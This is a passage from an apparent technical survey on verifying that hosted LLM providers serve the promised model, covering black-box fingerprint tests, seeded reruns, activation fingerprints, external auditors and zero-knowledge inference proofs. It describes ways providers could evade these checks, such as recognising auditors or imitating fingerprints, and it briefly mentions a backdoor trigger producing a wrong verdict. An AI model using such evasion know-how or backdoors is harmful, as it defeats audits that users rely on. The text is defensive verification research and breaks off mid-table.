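The counts above assume that the auditor knows what honest answers look like, but honest providers often use undocumented settings. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, deals with both such settings and partial substitution. Its test requires only text from the API, but the auditor must also have the promised model's weights. The test can distinguish the two cases because an unusual setting shifts all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that look odd on their own.

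1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The local copy scores how surprising each answer is. At position *t*, the surprisal *s*ₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. The model expects an average surprisal *H*ₜ there, with variance σₜ². The answer's score is *z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σσₜ².
3. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to cancelling out. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings.
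4. The auditor counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

To set the limit on odd-looking answers, the auditor generates honest answers locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and uses the configuration that produces the most odd-looking ones. In the main tests, the limit was between five and eight of the 200 answers. When 10% of the answers, about 20, come from the wrong model, the test detects the substitution if enough of them look odd.

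API-TAIL's developers tested it on 26 endpoints they considered honest, which served the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each endpoint. The allowance for undocumented settings is very important. If the plausible configurations had not included penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. The next table gives the test's power with 200 requests.

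| Promised model | Substitute | Maximum answer length | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 400 tokens | 69% | 99% | 100% |
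| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 400 tokens | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. With the same allowance for honest settings, the rank test and the MMD test never detected 10% substitution on short answers. API-TAIL's developers adapted both tests themselves, so the comparison may favour their own method, but the 1/*q*² law predicts that both tests would perform poorly.

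The third row is a reason for caution because the test almost never detected the substitute, which was the same previous release as in the row above but served by the developer's own platform. The power figures also come from artificial batches that randomly mix a substitute's real answers with answers from a local copy of the promised model. A provider could be harder to detect if it chose which requests to replace or adjusted the substitute's settings to make its answers look typical.

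### Fingerprints from single words

API-TAIL can't test a closed model because outsiders don't have its weights. Fingerprinting a closed model requires only a trusted place to buy access to it. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) shows that a fingerprint needs very little text. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57.

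The full fingerprint uses 10 such questions, on topics such as numbers, letters, colours and animals, in four languages. Bruckner collected up to 30 one-word answers to each of the 40 combinations from 165 models. The distance between two fingerprints is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the 40 combinations. It is 0 if each model gives each answer as often as the other does, and 1 if they never give the same answer. Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, while answers from different models were typically 0.46 apart.

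An auditor first records a fingerprint from a trusted source, such as the developer's own API, then accepts or rejects another endpoint by how far its fingerprint is from that record. Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight, or about 120 one-word answers. This is the error rate when the auditor rejects endpoints that serve the promised model as often as it accepts endpoints that serve a different one. With 16 combinations, an audit costs from a few hundredths of a cent to a few cents.

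An error rate of 7.3% is low enough to choose which endpoints to investigate, but too high to accuse anyone. If one endpoint in 20 serves a model other than the one promised, only about 40% of the endpoints the test flags will be doing so. The error rate comes from comparing a model with itself within the same collection of data. Fingerprints of the same model at two companies were typically 0.23 apart, and 10 of 34 such pairs were far enough apart that they could have passed for different models. Even OpenAI's GPT-4 differed noticeably between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own API. Bruckner also had to leave out every model that can't answer without hidden reasoning, because the fingerprint depends on the first word a model gives before any reasoning. This excludes some of the models a builder would most want to check.

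*KBF* (2026) instead uses facts at the edge of what a model knows, where models differ in what they recall. It compares a reseller's answers with those of the official API. In tests with 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

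### Hiding a mark in the reasoning summary

Some APIs return a short summary of the model's reasoning along with the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) presents SumMark, a system that puts a secret mark in this summary. SumMark needs the provider's cooperation during set-up but no access to its servers afterwards.

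1. A trusted auditor gives each model a secret set of about 30% of the vocabulary. The sets for different models overlap only partly.
2. The auditor trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, that makes the model use words from its set slightly more often.
3. The provider switches on the adapter when the model writes a reasoning summary, but not when it writes the answer. The system has to let the provider run the adapter without being able to copy it or learn the secret set.
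4. To check a response, the auditor counts how many words of the summary belong to the promised model's set and compares the count with what that model normally produces.

With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, SumMark detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming tasks. In the hardest case, it detected 87.4%. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well SumMark would work on a frontier model.

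Deleting or reordering parts of the summary hardly affected the test. Translating the summary into another language and back lowered the average detection rate to 79%. A provider can also try to forge the mark by training a cheaper model on marked summaries. In the worst case, the auditor accepted 63% of these forgeries.

Even a genuine mark doesn't prove that the promised model decided the answer. The provider could let a cheap model choose between RELEASE and HOLD, then have the promised model write a summary that justifies the verdict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that linking the two would take further measures, such as attestation of the provider's servers. The method already requires the provider's cooperation, so it best suits cases where a contract or regulation obliges the provider to take part.

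### The case against software-only tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated existing black-box tests against a provider that tries to evade them. Most failed even when the provider only quantized the model. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its 8-bit version's were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Benchmarks did little better, since Llama 3 70B solved 88.4% of a set of school mathematics problems and its 8-bit version solved 87.5%. Asking the model to identify itself revealed its family at most, and a line in the system prompt could change the reply.

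When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model and the rest from the promised model, the MMD test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. A provider could also evade testing by recognising benchmark questions and sending only those to the promised model.

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The paper found these more informative than text, but they varied with the hardware and software even when the weights were the same. Checks that use internal activations or a shared random seed can tolerate such variation, but they need the provider's help. A provider can also stop returning log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 candidates at each position and Anthropic returned none. A later version of the paper concludes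 that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends running the model in a TEE.

Results from 2026 weaken part of this argument, and a careless reseller now runs a real risk of getting caught. API-TAIL costs a few cents to run and usually catches a seller that replaces 10% of the answers with those of a clearly different model, even if the auditor doesn't know the seller's settings.

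An outside test still can't separate permitted compression from cheating unless the provider has stated which number format it uses. API-TAIL includes 8-bit and some 4-bit versions among its honest configurations, so it doesn't try to catch a provider that compresses the model this way. More sensitive tests can flag providers that are within their terms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared companies that sold the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which it attributes to differences in number formats and low-level software. Some of those companies may have broken no promise. A builder who cares about compression should therefore get the number format into the contract before paying for an audit.

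Providers may also still be able to evade these tests. The rank test's developers say they have not tried it against a provider that fully understands the method. Bruckner argues that a provider can't recognise questions an auditor can reword endlessly, but has not yet tested whether the fingerprint still works when the questions are reworded.

### Closed models have no outside reference

Outsiders can compare a closed model's official API only with its own earlier answers. They can sample it today and again next month, a use Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. A dated model name is supposed to refer to a fixed model, so a change under that name would be a good reason to ask the provider what happened.

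But this method detects only drift. If a provider publishes benchmark scores for a model but serves a compressed version from the first day, every answer outsiders collect comes from the compressed version. Those answers become the reference, and all later tests pass. Outsiders could rerun the published benchmarks, but compression may lower the scores by less than the random variation between runs.

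The one partial exception is a provider that secretly serves a model outsiders already know, since the fingerprints may match. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 away from an open Qwen model, about the usual distance between two samples of a single model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, and a company may legitimately build on an open model. The method would not expose a provider that served a smaller private model, because nobody outside would have its fingerprint.

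### A provider that recognises the test

A provider can pass all of these tests by serving the promised model to the auditor and a different one to some other callers. Sending natural prompts, once each, makes the auditor harder to spot, but the provider can still recognize the escrow agent by its fixed question.

A provider may be able to pass these tests without serving the promised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites 2026 work showing that developers can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Bruckner answers that imitating a model on every everyday question would amount to running it. That is a fair point about perfect imitation, but a provider only has to imitate the kinds of answers that auditors check.

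A builder can make cheating harder by testing with requests that look like the real ones. The escrow service could mix invented contracts and deliveries with genuine cases, sending them all through the same account with the same question. If the provider can't tell them apart, it has to treat them alike, and the sample sizes above apply again. This protection fails if the contractor is working with someone at the provider, because the contractor can tell that person which delivery is real.

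## Recomputing the provider's answers

Someone who holds the model's weights can check a real request, such as the one that decided the escrow payment, without needing test questions. They run the promised model on the request and compare the result with the provider's answer. This works against a provider that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the checker can pick a request after the provider has answered it. However, even an honest provider's answer may differ from the checker's result.

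### Why the same request gives different answers

The same request can get different answers even at temperature zero, where a server always picks the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add several numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A model does a vast number of such additions for each token, in an order that depends on the hardware.

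That order often depends on the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), argues that hosted models give varying answers mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server. If RELEASE and HOLD are almost tied, another customer's request could therefore change the escrow agent's verdict. The type and number of chips also matter. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output can grow into a different chain of thought.

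Engineers can remove much of this variation with batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Vosti* (2026) notes that these went from a blog post to options in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, in under a year. However, they slow the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang's version, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines original. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput on a server handling 11 requests fell by 56% when one of them required determinism, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads requests so that the ordinary fast kernels always receive inputs of controlled shapes, and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

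The guarantees are also incomplete. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists array sizes that the option doesn't yet support when several chips share a model. *Vosti* found mismatches in the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang after varying the batch size, how the server splits long prompts, and how it reuses earlier work.

If a provider's system were fully deterministic, a checker with the same software and chips could rerun a request and require an identical answer. But providers use many different set-ups, so Karvonen and colleagues expect checkers will still need tests that tolerate some rounding noise.

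### Rerunning with the same random seed

Their main method, Token-DiFR, removes the largest source of variation, the random choice of tokens. Many servers make this choice by adding a random number to each candidate token's logit (its raw score) and picking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the sampling code can generate them again. The check works as follows:

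1. The provider answers the request using a seed that the checker knows. It sends nothing besides the answer.
2. The checker feeds the request and the complete answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This often achieves three to five times the throughput of generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.
3. At each position, the checker regenerates the random numbers *g* and computes *zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ* for every candidate token *i*, where *ℓ* is the logit and *T* the temperature.
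4. The provider's token gets the score δ = max(*z*) − *z*(provider's token). The score is zero if the checker would have picked the same token. The checker caps very large scores.
5. The checker averages the scores of many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set with honest runs.

Suppose the promised model gives HOLD a probability of 97% and RELEASE 3%, which puts HOLD's logit 3.5 higher. At temperature 1, the random numbers from the seed add 0.2 to HOLD and 1.0 to RELEASE, so HOLD still wins by 2.7. If the provider returned RELEASE, that token would get a score of 2.7, the gap between it and HOLD. The provider can't avoid this by drawing twenty answers and choosing its favourite, because the other draws would use random numbers that don't come from the agreed seed. The provider must not choose the seed itself, because it could try many in advance and pick one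 that produces the answer it wants.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The table shows how well the check separated altered set-ups from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered set-up scores higher than one from an honest set-up, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

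| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The small temperature change is hard to detect here because the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware. When the checker used the same chips and software as the provider, it needed only a few thousand tokens to detect the change. The check also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, a change that the rank test on text alone mostly missed.

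A one-word verdict gives the checker only one score. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 10,000 tokens from an honest provider scored above 2, so a score of 2.7 would be strong evidence against the provider. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, when an honest provider and the checker used different chips, about one token in 1,000 scored above 4, so the same score would be much weaker evidence. (These counts leave out tokens that the checker's sampling filters had excluded.) A reasoning model writes many more tokens before its verdict, which gives the checker more evidence, but the checker must then see the hidden reasoning too.

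Generating text at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so the checker doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit version, and its answers were close to an 8-bit reference. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

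A dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures. An escrow agent could avoid this by making its real requests at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues also haven't tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one draft tokens for it to accept or reject. Each variant would need its own version of the check.

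### Fingerprints of internal activity

A checker can learn more from each token if the provider also reveals something about the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a short code. The checker runs the model once over the request and answer and compares its own activations with the recorded ones. The method uses large activations because rounding errors affect them less than they affect small ones.

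The comparison allows for some mismatch. Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much. Runs with the correct model and prompt produced at most 28 mismatched exponents across various chips and software. Adding hidden instructions, including a short one to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments, but its margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model was small. Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt changes and light retraining to be much harder to detect.

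They also warn that customers could search for prompts that magnify rounding errors enough to make an honest provider fail the check. The escrow agent's buyer could use such a prompt to block the payment, just as the buyer could use text that triggers the provider's safety classifiers.

Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses random combinations of the activations instead of the largest activations, and it needs no shared seed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it distinguished runs with 4-bit weights from honest runs with a score of 0.9997 after only two tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed about 300 for a similar result.

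Both kinds of fingerprint show that the promised model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. This weakness matters more to the escrow agent than compression does. Someone at the provider could type RELEASE, or have a small model write the reply, then run the promised model over the request and reply and send genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheating provider would still have to run the promised model and so lose the savings it wanted. But by their own figures, processing a finished text is several times more efficient than generating one, so some savings may remain. For critical applications, they recommend combining activations with Token-DiFR, so that the checker also tests how the provider chose the tokens.

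### SVIP and its secret

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, designed a check that doesn't require the user to run the large model. It relies on a platform, a company that connects users with providers:

1. The platform, which has the weights, trains several small networks. One turns the promised model's activations for a request into a compact vector. Another predicts a label from that vector. The correct label depends on the request and on a secret that the platform gives only to the user.
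2. The provider receives an encoded form of the secret. It runs the promised model on the request and returns the vector with its answer.
3. The user computes the correct label and the label predicted from the vector, and accepts if the two are close. Another model's activations should give a poor prediction, because the networks were trained only on the promised model.

Sun and colleagues tested the check on five promised models with 13 to 70 billion parameters and substitutes with at most 7 billion. It wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest responses and accepted at most 2.4% of dishonest ones. They calculate that combining 30 requests would reduce both error rates to below one in 100,000. The escrow agent makes only one request, so requiring a pass would block about one honest verdict in 25.

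Without the secret, a provider could compute the label itself and search for a matching vector, an attack that succeeded 99.9% of the time. Even with a secret, a provider can gradually train a small model to imitate the right vectors, so the platform has to replace each secret after a few hundred requests.

The vector also depends only on the request, so it can't show which model produced the answer. A provider could run the promised model on the contract and delivery, return a valid vector, and use a cheaper model to write the verdict.

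### Committing before the check

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) proposes making the provider commit to its evidence before it learns what the checker will examine. The scheme uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

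1. The provider records the 32 strongest features at each token position of the request and answer.
2. It combines hashes of these records into a single value, called a Merkle root, which it publishes with the answer. Any later change to a record would no longer fit the root.
3. The checker picks random positions. The provider reveals the records for those positions, along with the hashes that link them to the root.
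4. The checker compares the revealed features with a library of expected features for 96 probe prompts. The score is the average difference, measured in units of normal variation between honest runs. For the model Qwen3-1.7B, a score above 1.509, the highest in 112 honest runs, leads to rejection.

Liu considers four strategies that a provider could follow.

| Strategy | What the provider does | Result |
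|---|---|---|
| A. Honest service | The promised model answers, and the provider commits to its features | Passes |
| B. Substitution | A cheaper model answers, and the provider commits to that model's features | All seven substitutes tested on Qwen3-1.7B failed |
| C. Parallel run | A cheaper model answers while the promised model runs alongside to supply the features | Passes, but takes 97% as long as honest service |
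| D. Trained imitation | The provider trains a cheaper model to produce similar features, then uses strategy B | All tested versions failed, the best with 2.78 times the permitted score |

Fabricating the features without running any model doesn't work either. Liu calculated the best possible forgery for Qwen3-1.7B, and it scored 29 times the threshold.

The parallel run is the important exception. Liu reasonably argues that a provider trying to cut costs would have little reason to do it, because it saves almost nothing. That argument offers little reassurance to the escrow agent's buyer, because someone who could redirect 100,000 dollars would willingly pay for an extra run of the model.

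The evidence is also narrow. Liu tested models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones that motivate the scheme, and measured the overhead of the parallel run on a single graphics processor. Liu excluded full retraining of the substitute and the strongest attacks by someone who knows the scoring rule. The honest runs were synthetic, and even for those the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6%. Since the library describes 96 particular prompts, it is unclear how an honest answer to an ordinary request, such as a long software contract, would score.

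### What each check costs

The provider's extra work is small for all of these methods. They differ more in when somebody needs access to the weights.

| Method | Sent with the answer | Checker's work | Provider's extra work | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Nothing | One pass of the model | None | For every check |
| Activation-DiFR | 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for equal accuracy | One pass of the model | A small calculation for each recorded token | For every check |
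| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | One pass of the model (81 ms for a 13-billion-parameter model) | 0.26 ms per token | For every check |
| SVIP | About 4 kilobytes per request | Two small networks (5.6 ms for the same model) | 1.7 ms per request | During set-up |
| Committed features | 224 bytes per request | Comparison with the library | 18.5% more time for single requests, at most 2.1% in batches of 32 | During set-up |

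Anyone can do this work with an open model, but the escrow agent's buyer and contractor can't use any of the methods on their own if the model is closed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that reruns and activation fingerprints work for a checker who has the weights, the model's full input text and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. Song proposes that the provider generate a zero-knowledge proof instead. Without such a proof, the users need an auditor to whom the provider gives access.

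### An auditor who holds the weights

The auditor would need the weights, hidden prompts, filters, number format and sampling code that the provider uses to serve the model. It should receive them before the audited request, because a provider that could supply the hidden prompt afterwards could add whatever instruction would explain a suspicious answer.

The auditor also has to know that its copy is the promised model. The provider could publish a weight commitment (a cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them) when it releases the model, and the auditor would check its copy against the commitment. This check wouldn't expose a model that the provider had compressed from the first day.

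Next, the auditor needs real traffic, chosen by someone other than the provider. As in tests from outside, random sampling catches frequent cheating but easily misses a single altered answer. An auditor who sampled 1% of all requests would have a 99% chance of missing the escrow verdict.

An escrow agent can have its verdict audited every time, so that catching a wrong one doesn't depend on chance. The enclave would send the auditor the request, the reply and the seed, and the provider would supply the hidden reasoning. The auditor would rerun the model over the text and sign the result, and the program would pay only if the auditor confirmed RELEASE. The extra pass costs very little compared with a payment of 100,000 dollars. If RELEASE and HOLD were almost tied in the rerun, the program could treat the result as HOLD, since rounding noise might have decided between them.

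Secrecy is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The weights are among a provider's most valuable possessions, and each auditor's copy is another one that somebody could steal. The provider could keep the copy on its own premises, but the auditor would then have to make sure the provider didn't tamper with the machine doing the checking. Liu describes AFTUNE, a 2026 research system for proprietary models that records traces of a model's computation and spot-checks them inside a TEE, with an overhead of 14 to 83%. The auditor also has to read the customers' requests, so one more company would see the contractor's unpaid-for software.

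An auditor's independence depends on who appoints and pays them. A provider that can dismiss its auditor after a bad report has some power over what the auditor writes. The buyer and contractor could pay for each check themselves, but they would still need the provider to grant access.

Model developers already have what they need to check their own service. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using their methods for this, and mention token-selection errors that Anthropic took weeks to find. In one simulation of such a bug, the server picked one token in 100 at random from the most probable candidates. Averaging Token-DiFR scores failed to reveal the mildest form of the bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but counting only rare, very large scores revealed it within 10,000 tokens. An internal check helps an honest provider find mistakes, but outsiders still have to take the provider's word for the result.

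A developer can also audit other companies that serve its model. Moonshot AI did a simpler version of this with its open model Kimi K2 in 2025. It compared how often and how correctly each vendor's copy called tools, and some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity with the reference. The developer of a closed model could check its resellers in the same way, or more strictly by rerunning their answers. It could not independently audit its own API, however.

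With a per-payment audit, neither the provider nor the auditor could forge a RELEASE alone. An honest auditor would catch a provider that changed the verdict, and a dishonest auditor could not create a RELEASE that the provider never sent. Either company could still block a legitimate payment by refusing to answer, and either could leak the contractor's code. The audit also would not protect users from hidden behaviour in the model, because a trigger phrase in the delivery would produce the same RELEASE when the auditor ran the same weights.

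## Proving the computation cryptographically

An auditor who reruns the escrow agent's request needs a copy of the provider's weights, which the provider may refuse to share. The provider could instead publish a weight commitment and attach to each reply a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced it. The buyer and the contractor could check the proof on an ordinary computer, without trusting an auditor or a chip maker.

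### Commitments and proofs

In the simplest weight commitment, the provider hashes the weights with a random number, called the salt, and publishes the hash. The commitment is *binding* because nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash, so the provider can't switch models without publishing a new one. It is *hiding* because nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, and the salt stops anyone from testing guesses. Most systems use a Merkle root, which lets the provider prove facts about one piece of the weights without processing the rest.

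A zero-knowledge proof connects the commitment to a reply. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. Everyone knows the model's architecture *A* (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), the request *x*, the reply *y* and the commitment Com(*W*). Only the provider knows the weights *W*. It computes a proof π, and the user runs a public program:

Verify(*A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*), π) → accept or reject

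The program should accept only if there are weights that match the commitment and turn *x* into *y*. A good proof system has three properties:

- *Completeness*: an honest provider can produce a proof that passes.
- *Soundness*: a provider can't produce a passing proof of a false statement, except with a tiny probability, the soundness error.
- *Zero knowledge*: the user learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights.

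Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that the product of matrices *M* and *N* is *P*. A checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *M*(*Nr*) with *Pr*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications by the standard method, while this test takes three million. If the checker does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime *p* and draws each number in *r* from the *p* possible remainders, a wrong *P* passes the test with probability at most 1 in *p*. Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the checker never sees the matrices.

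Such a test works only if the provider can't predict the random numbers. In a live exchange, the checker sends them after the provider has committed to its results. To avoid the exchange, most systems have the provider derive the numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to. Anyone can check the proof later, but a provider that dislikes the numbers can change a salt to get new ones. A sound design must stay secure against many such attempts.

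The proof hides the weights from users, but the provider can still read the request, so the code the contractor has not been paid for is as exposed as before.

### Proving every layer

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves a model one layer at a time:

1. The provider publishes the weight commitment.
2. It runs the model on the request and commits to the activations that pass from each layer to the next.
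3. For each layer, it proves that the committed weights turn the layer's committed input into its committed output.
4. The user checks every proof, then checks that each layer's input commitment equals the previous layer's output commitment and that the last one matches the reply.

If the reply is wrong, there must be a first layer where the computation went wrong. At that layer, the provider must have either proved a false statement or found two sets of activations that fit the same commitment. Adding the probabilities of these events across the layers of a 32-layer model gives a total soundness error of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

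Some steps, such as exponentials, don't reduce to additions and multiplications. NanoZK looks up their results in tables of 65,536 precomputed values. In Wang's tests, these lookups changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by less than 0.0001.

The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model, but slow to produce. On one processor, the attention part of a layer took 0.9 seconds to prove at a width of 16 numbers per token and 184 seconds at a width of 256. Wang proved complete layers only up to a width of 128, which took 94 seconds each, because proving wider ones took more memory than was available. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of width 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a graphics processor (GPU), or about 14 minutes in total. An audit could save time by checking only the layers that influence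 the output most, but a provider that can guess which layers the auditor will skip can cheat in those.

Other systems have since proved the outputs of far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. The prototype works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the prototype processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

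Solberg's own system, Sable, proved all 64 layers of the open model Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. This cost 6.4 cents, which is negligible next to a payment of 100,000 dollars. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models for now.

### The integer version and the served version

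A proof uses exact equations between whole numbers, but servers compute with rounded numbers whose last digits depend on the hardware and the batch. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a slightly different one that uses integers and in which every rounding step follows a fixed rule.

Solberg found that the integer and ordinary 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured just under 85% agreement for their integer model. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These differences may do little harm to quality. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit ones on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

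Disagreements between the integer model and the ordinary one cause trouble for a provider that serves the ordinary model and proves the integer one. At 86.3% agreement per token, and if disagreements were independent, the integer version would reproduce a 20-token reply only about 5% of the time, so an honest provider would usually be unable to prove its reply. The provider can avoid this by serving the integer version itself, as Solberg intends. Customers then get the model that the proof covers, though the benchmark scores they have read may be for the ordinary model.

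At least one company, the start-up Attestable, is trying to sell such proofs. It announced in August 2026 that it had solved the practical problem, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. According to Attestable's technical post, it still converts matrix products to integers but proves the other operations in floating point. As of August 12, Attestable had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not review its soundness.

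### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to prove that a reply came from a closed model running on the provider's ordinary software. It saves work by checking randomly chosen parts of the computation, and it allows a limited rounding error in each part.

The provider's commitment, called `model_id`, covers most of the served configuration. It fixes the weights in the exact number format that the servers use, the tokenizer, the hidden prompts, the rule for sampling tokens and the secret key that supplies the randomness for sampling. It also fixes a rounding contract, which limits the error allowed in each type of operation. The provider publishes a single set-up proof that the commitment is well formed. If the provider edits a hidden prompt, it has to publish a new `model_id`, so a relying party would notice that something had changed, though not what.

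A reply then goes through these steps:

1. The client sends a nonce with the request, to prevent replays of old proofs.
2. The server answers as usual. Small additions to its software record the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step, without changing them.
3. After the reply ends, the provider commits to the whole record and the reply.
4. A hash of these commitments selects random blocks (small units of the computation) and random tokens. A block that takes more work is more likely to come up.
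5. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded input and the committed weights, within the permitted rounding error.
6. For each selected token, it recomputes the model's scores from the recorded result of the last layer and proves that the committed sampling rule could have picked that token.
7. Anyone with the `model_id`, the request, the reply and the proof can check the result.

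Each block starts from its own recorded input, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer as they do between a server and an integer model. If honest replies sometimes failed the test, the failures would leak information about activations the proof is supposed to hide. Song therefore sets the limits so that honest computation always passes, provided the hardware and software meet the contract. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks failed. But a default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, broke the contract by a factor of up to 39 on two small models, so providers would have to configure their servers carefully.

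Local checks can miss skipped work because a block whose inputs are all zero correctly outputs zeros. In one test, a simulated provider skipped every other layer and recorded zeros in the gaps. This saved 38% of the work, yet only 0.01% of the work counted as bad. Song fixed this by also checking the blocks that feed a selected block, up to three steps back. Under that rule, 98.7% of the same provider's work counted as bad.

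The largest runs show how far this is from production use. Preparation includes committing to the recorded history and building the equations.

| Model | Random samples | Proving time (with preparation) | Proof size | Checking time |
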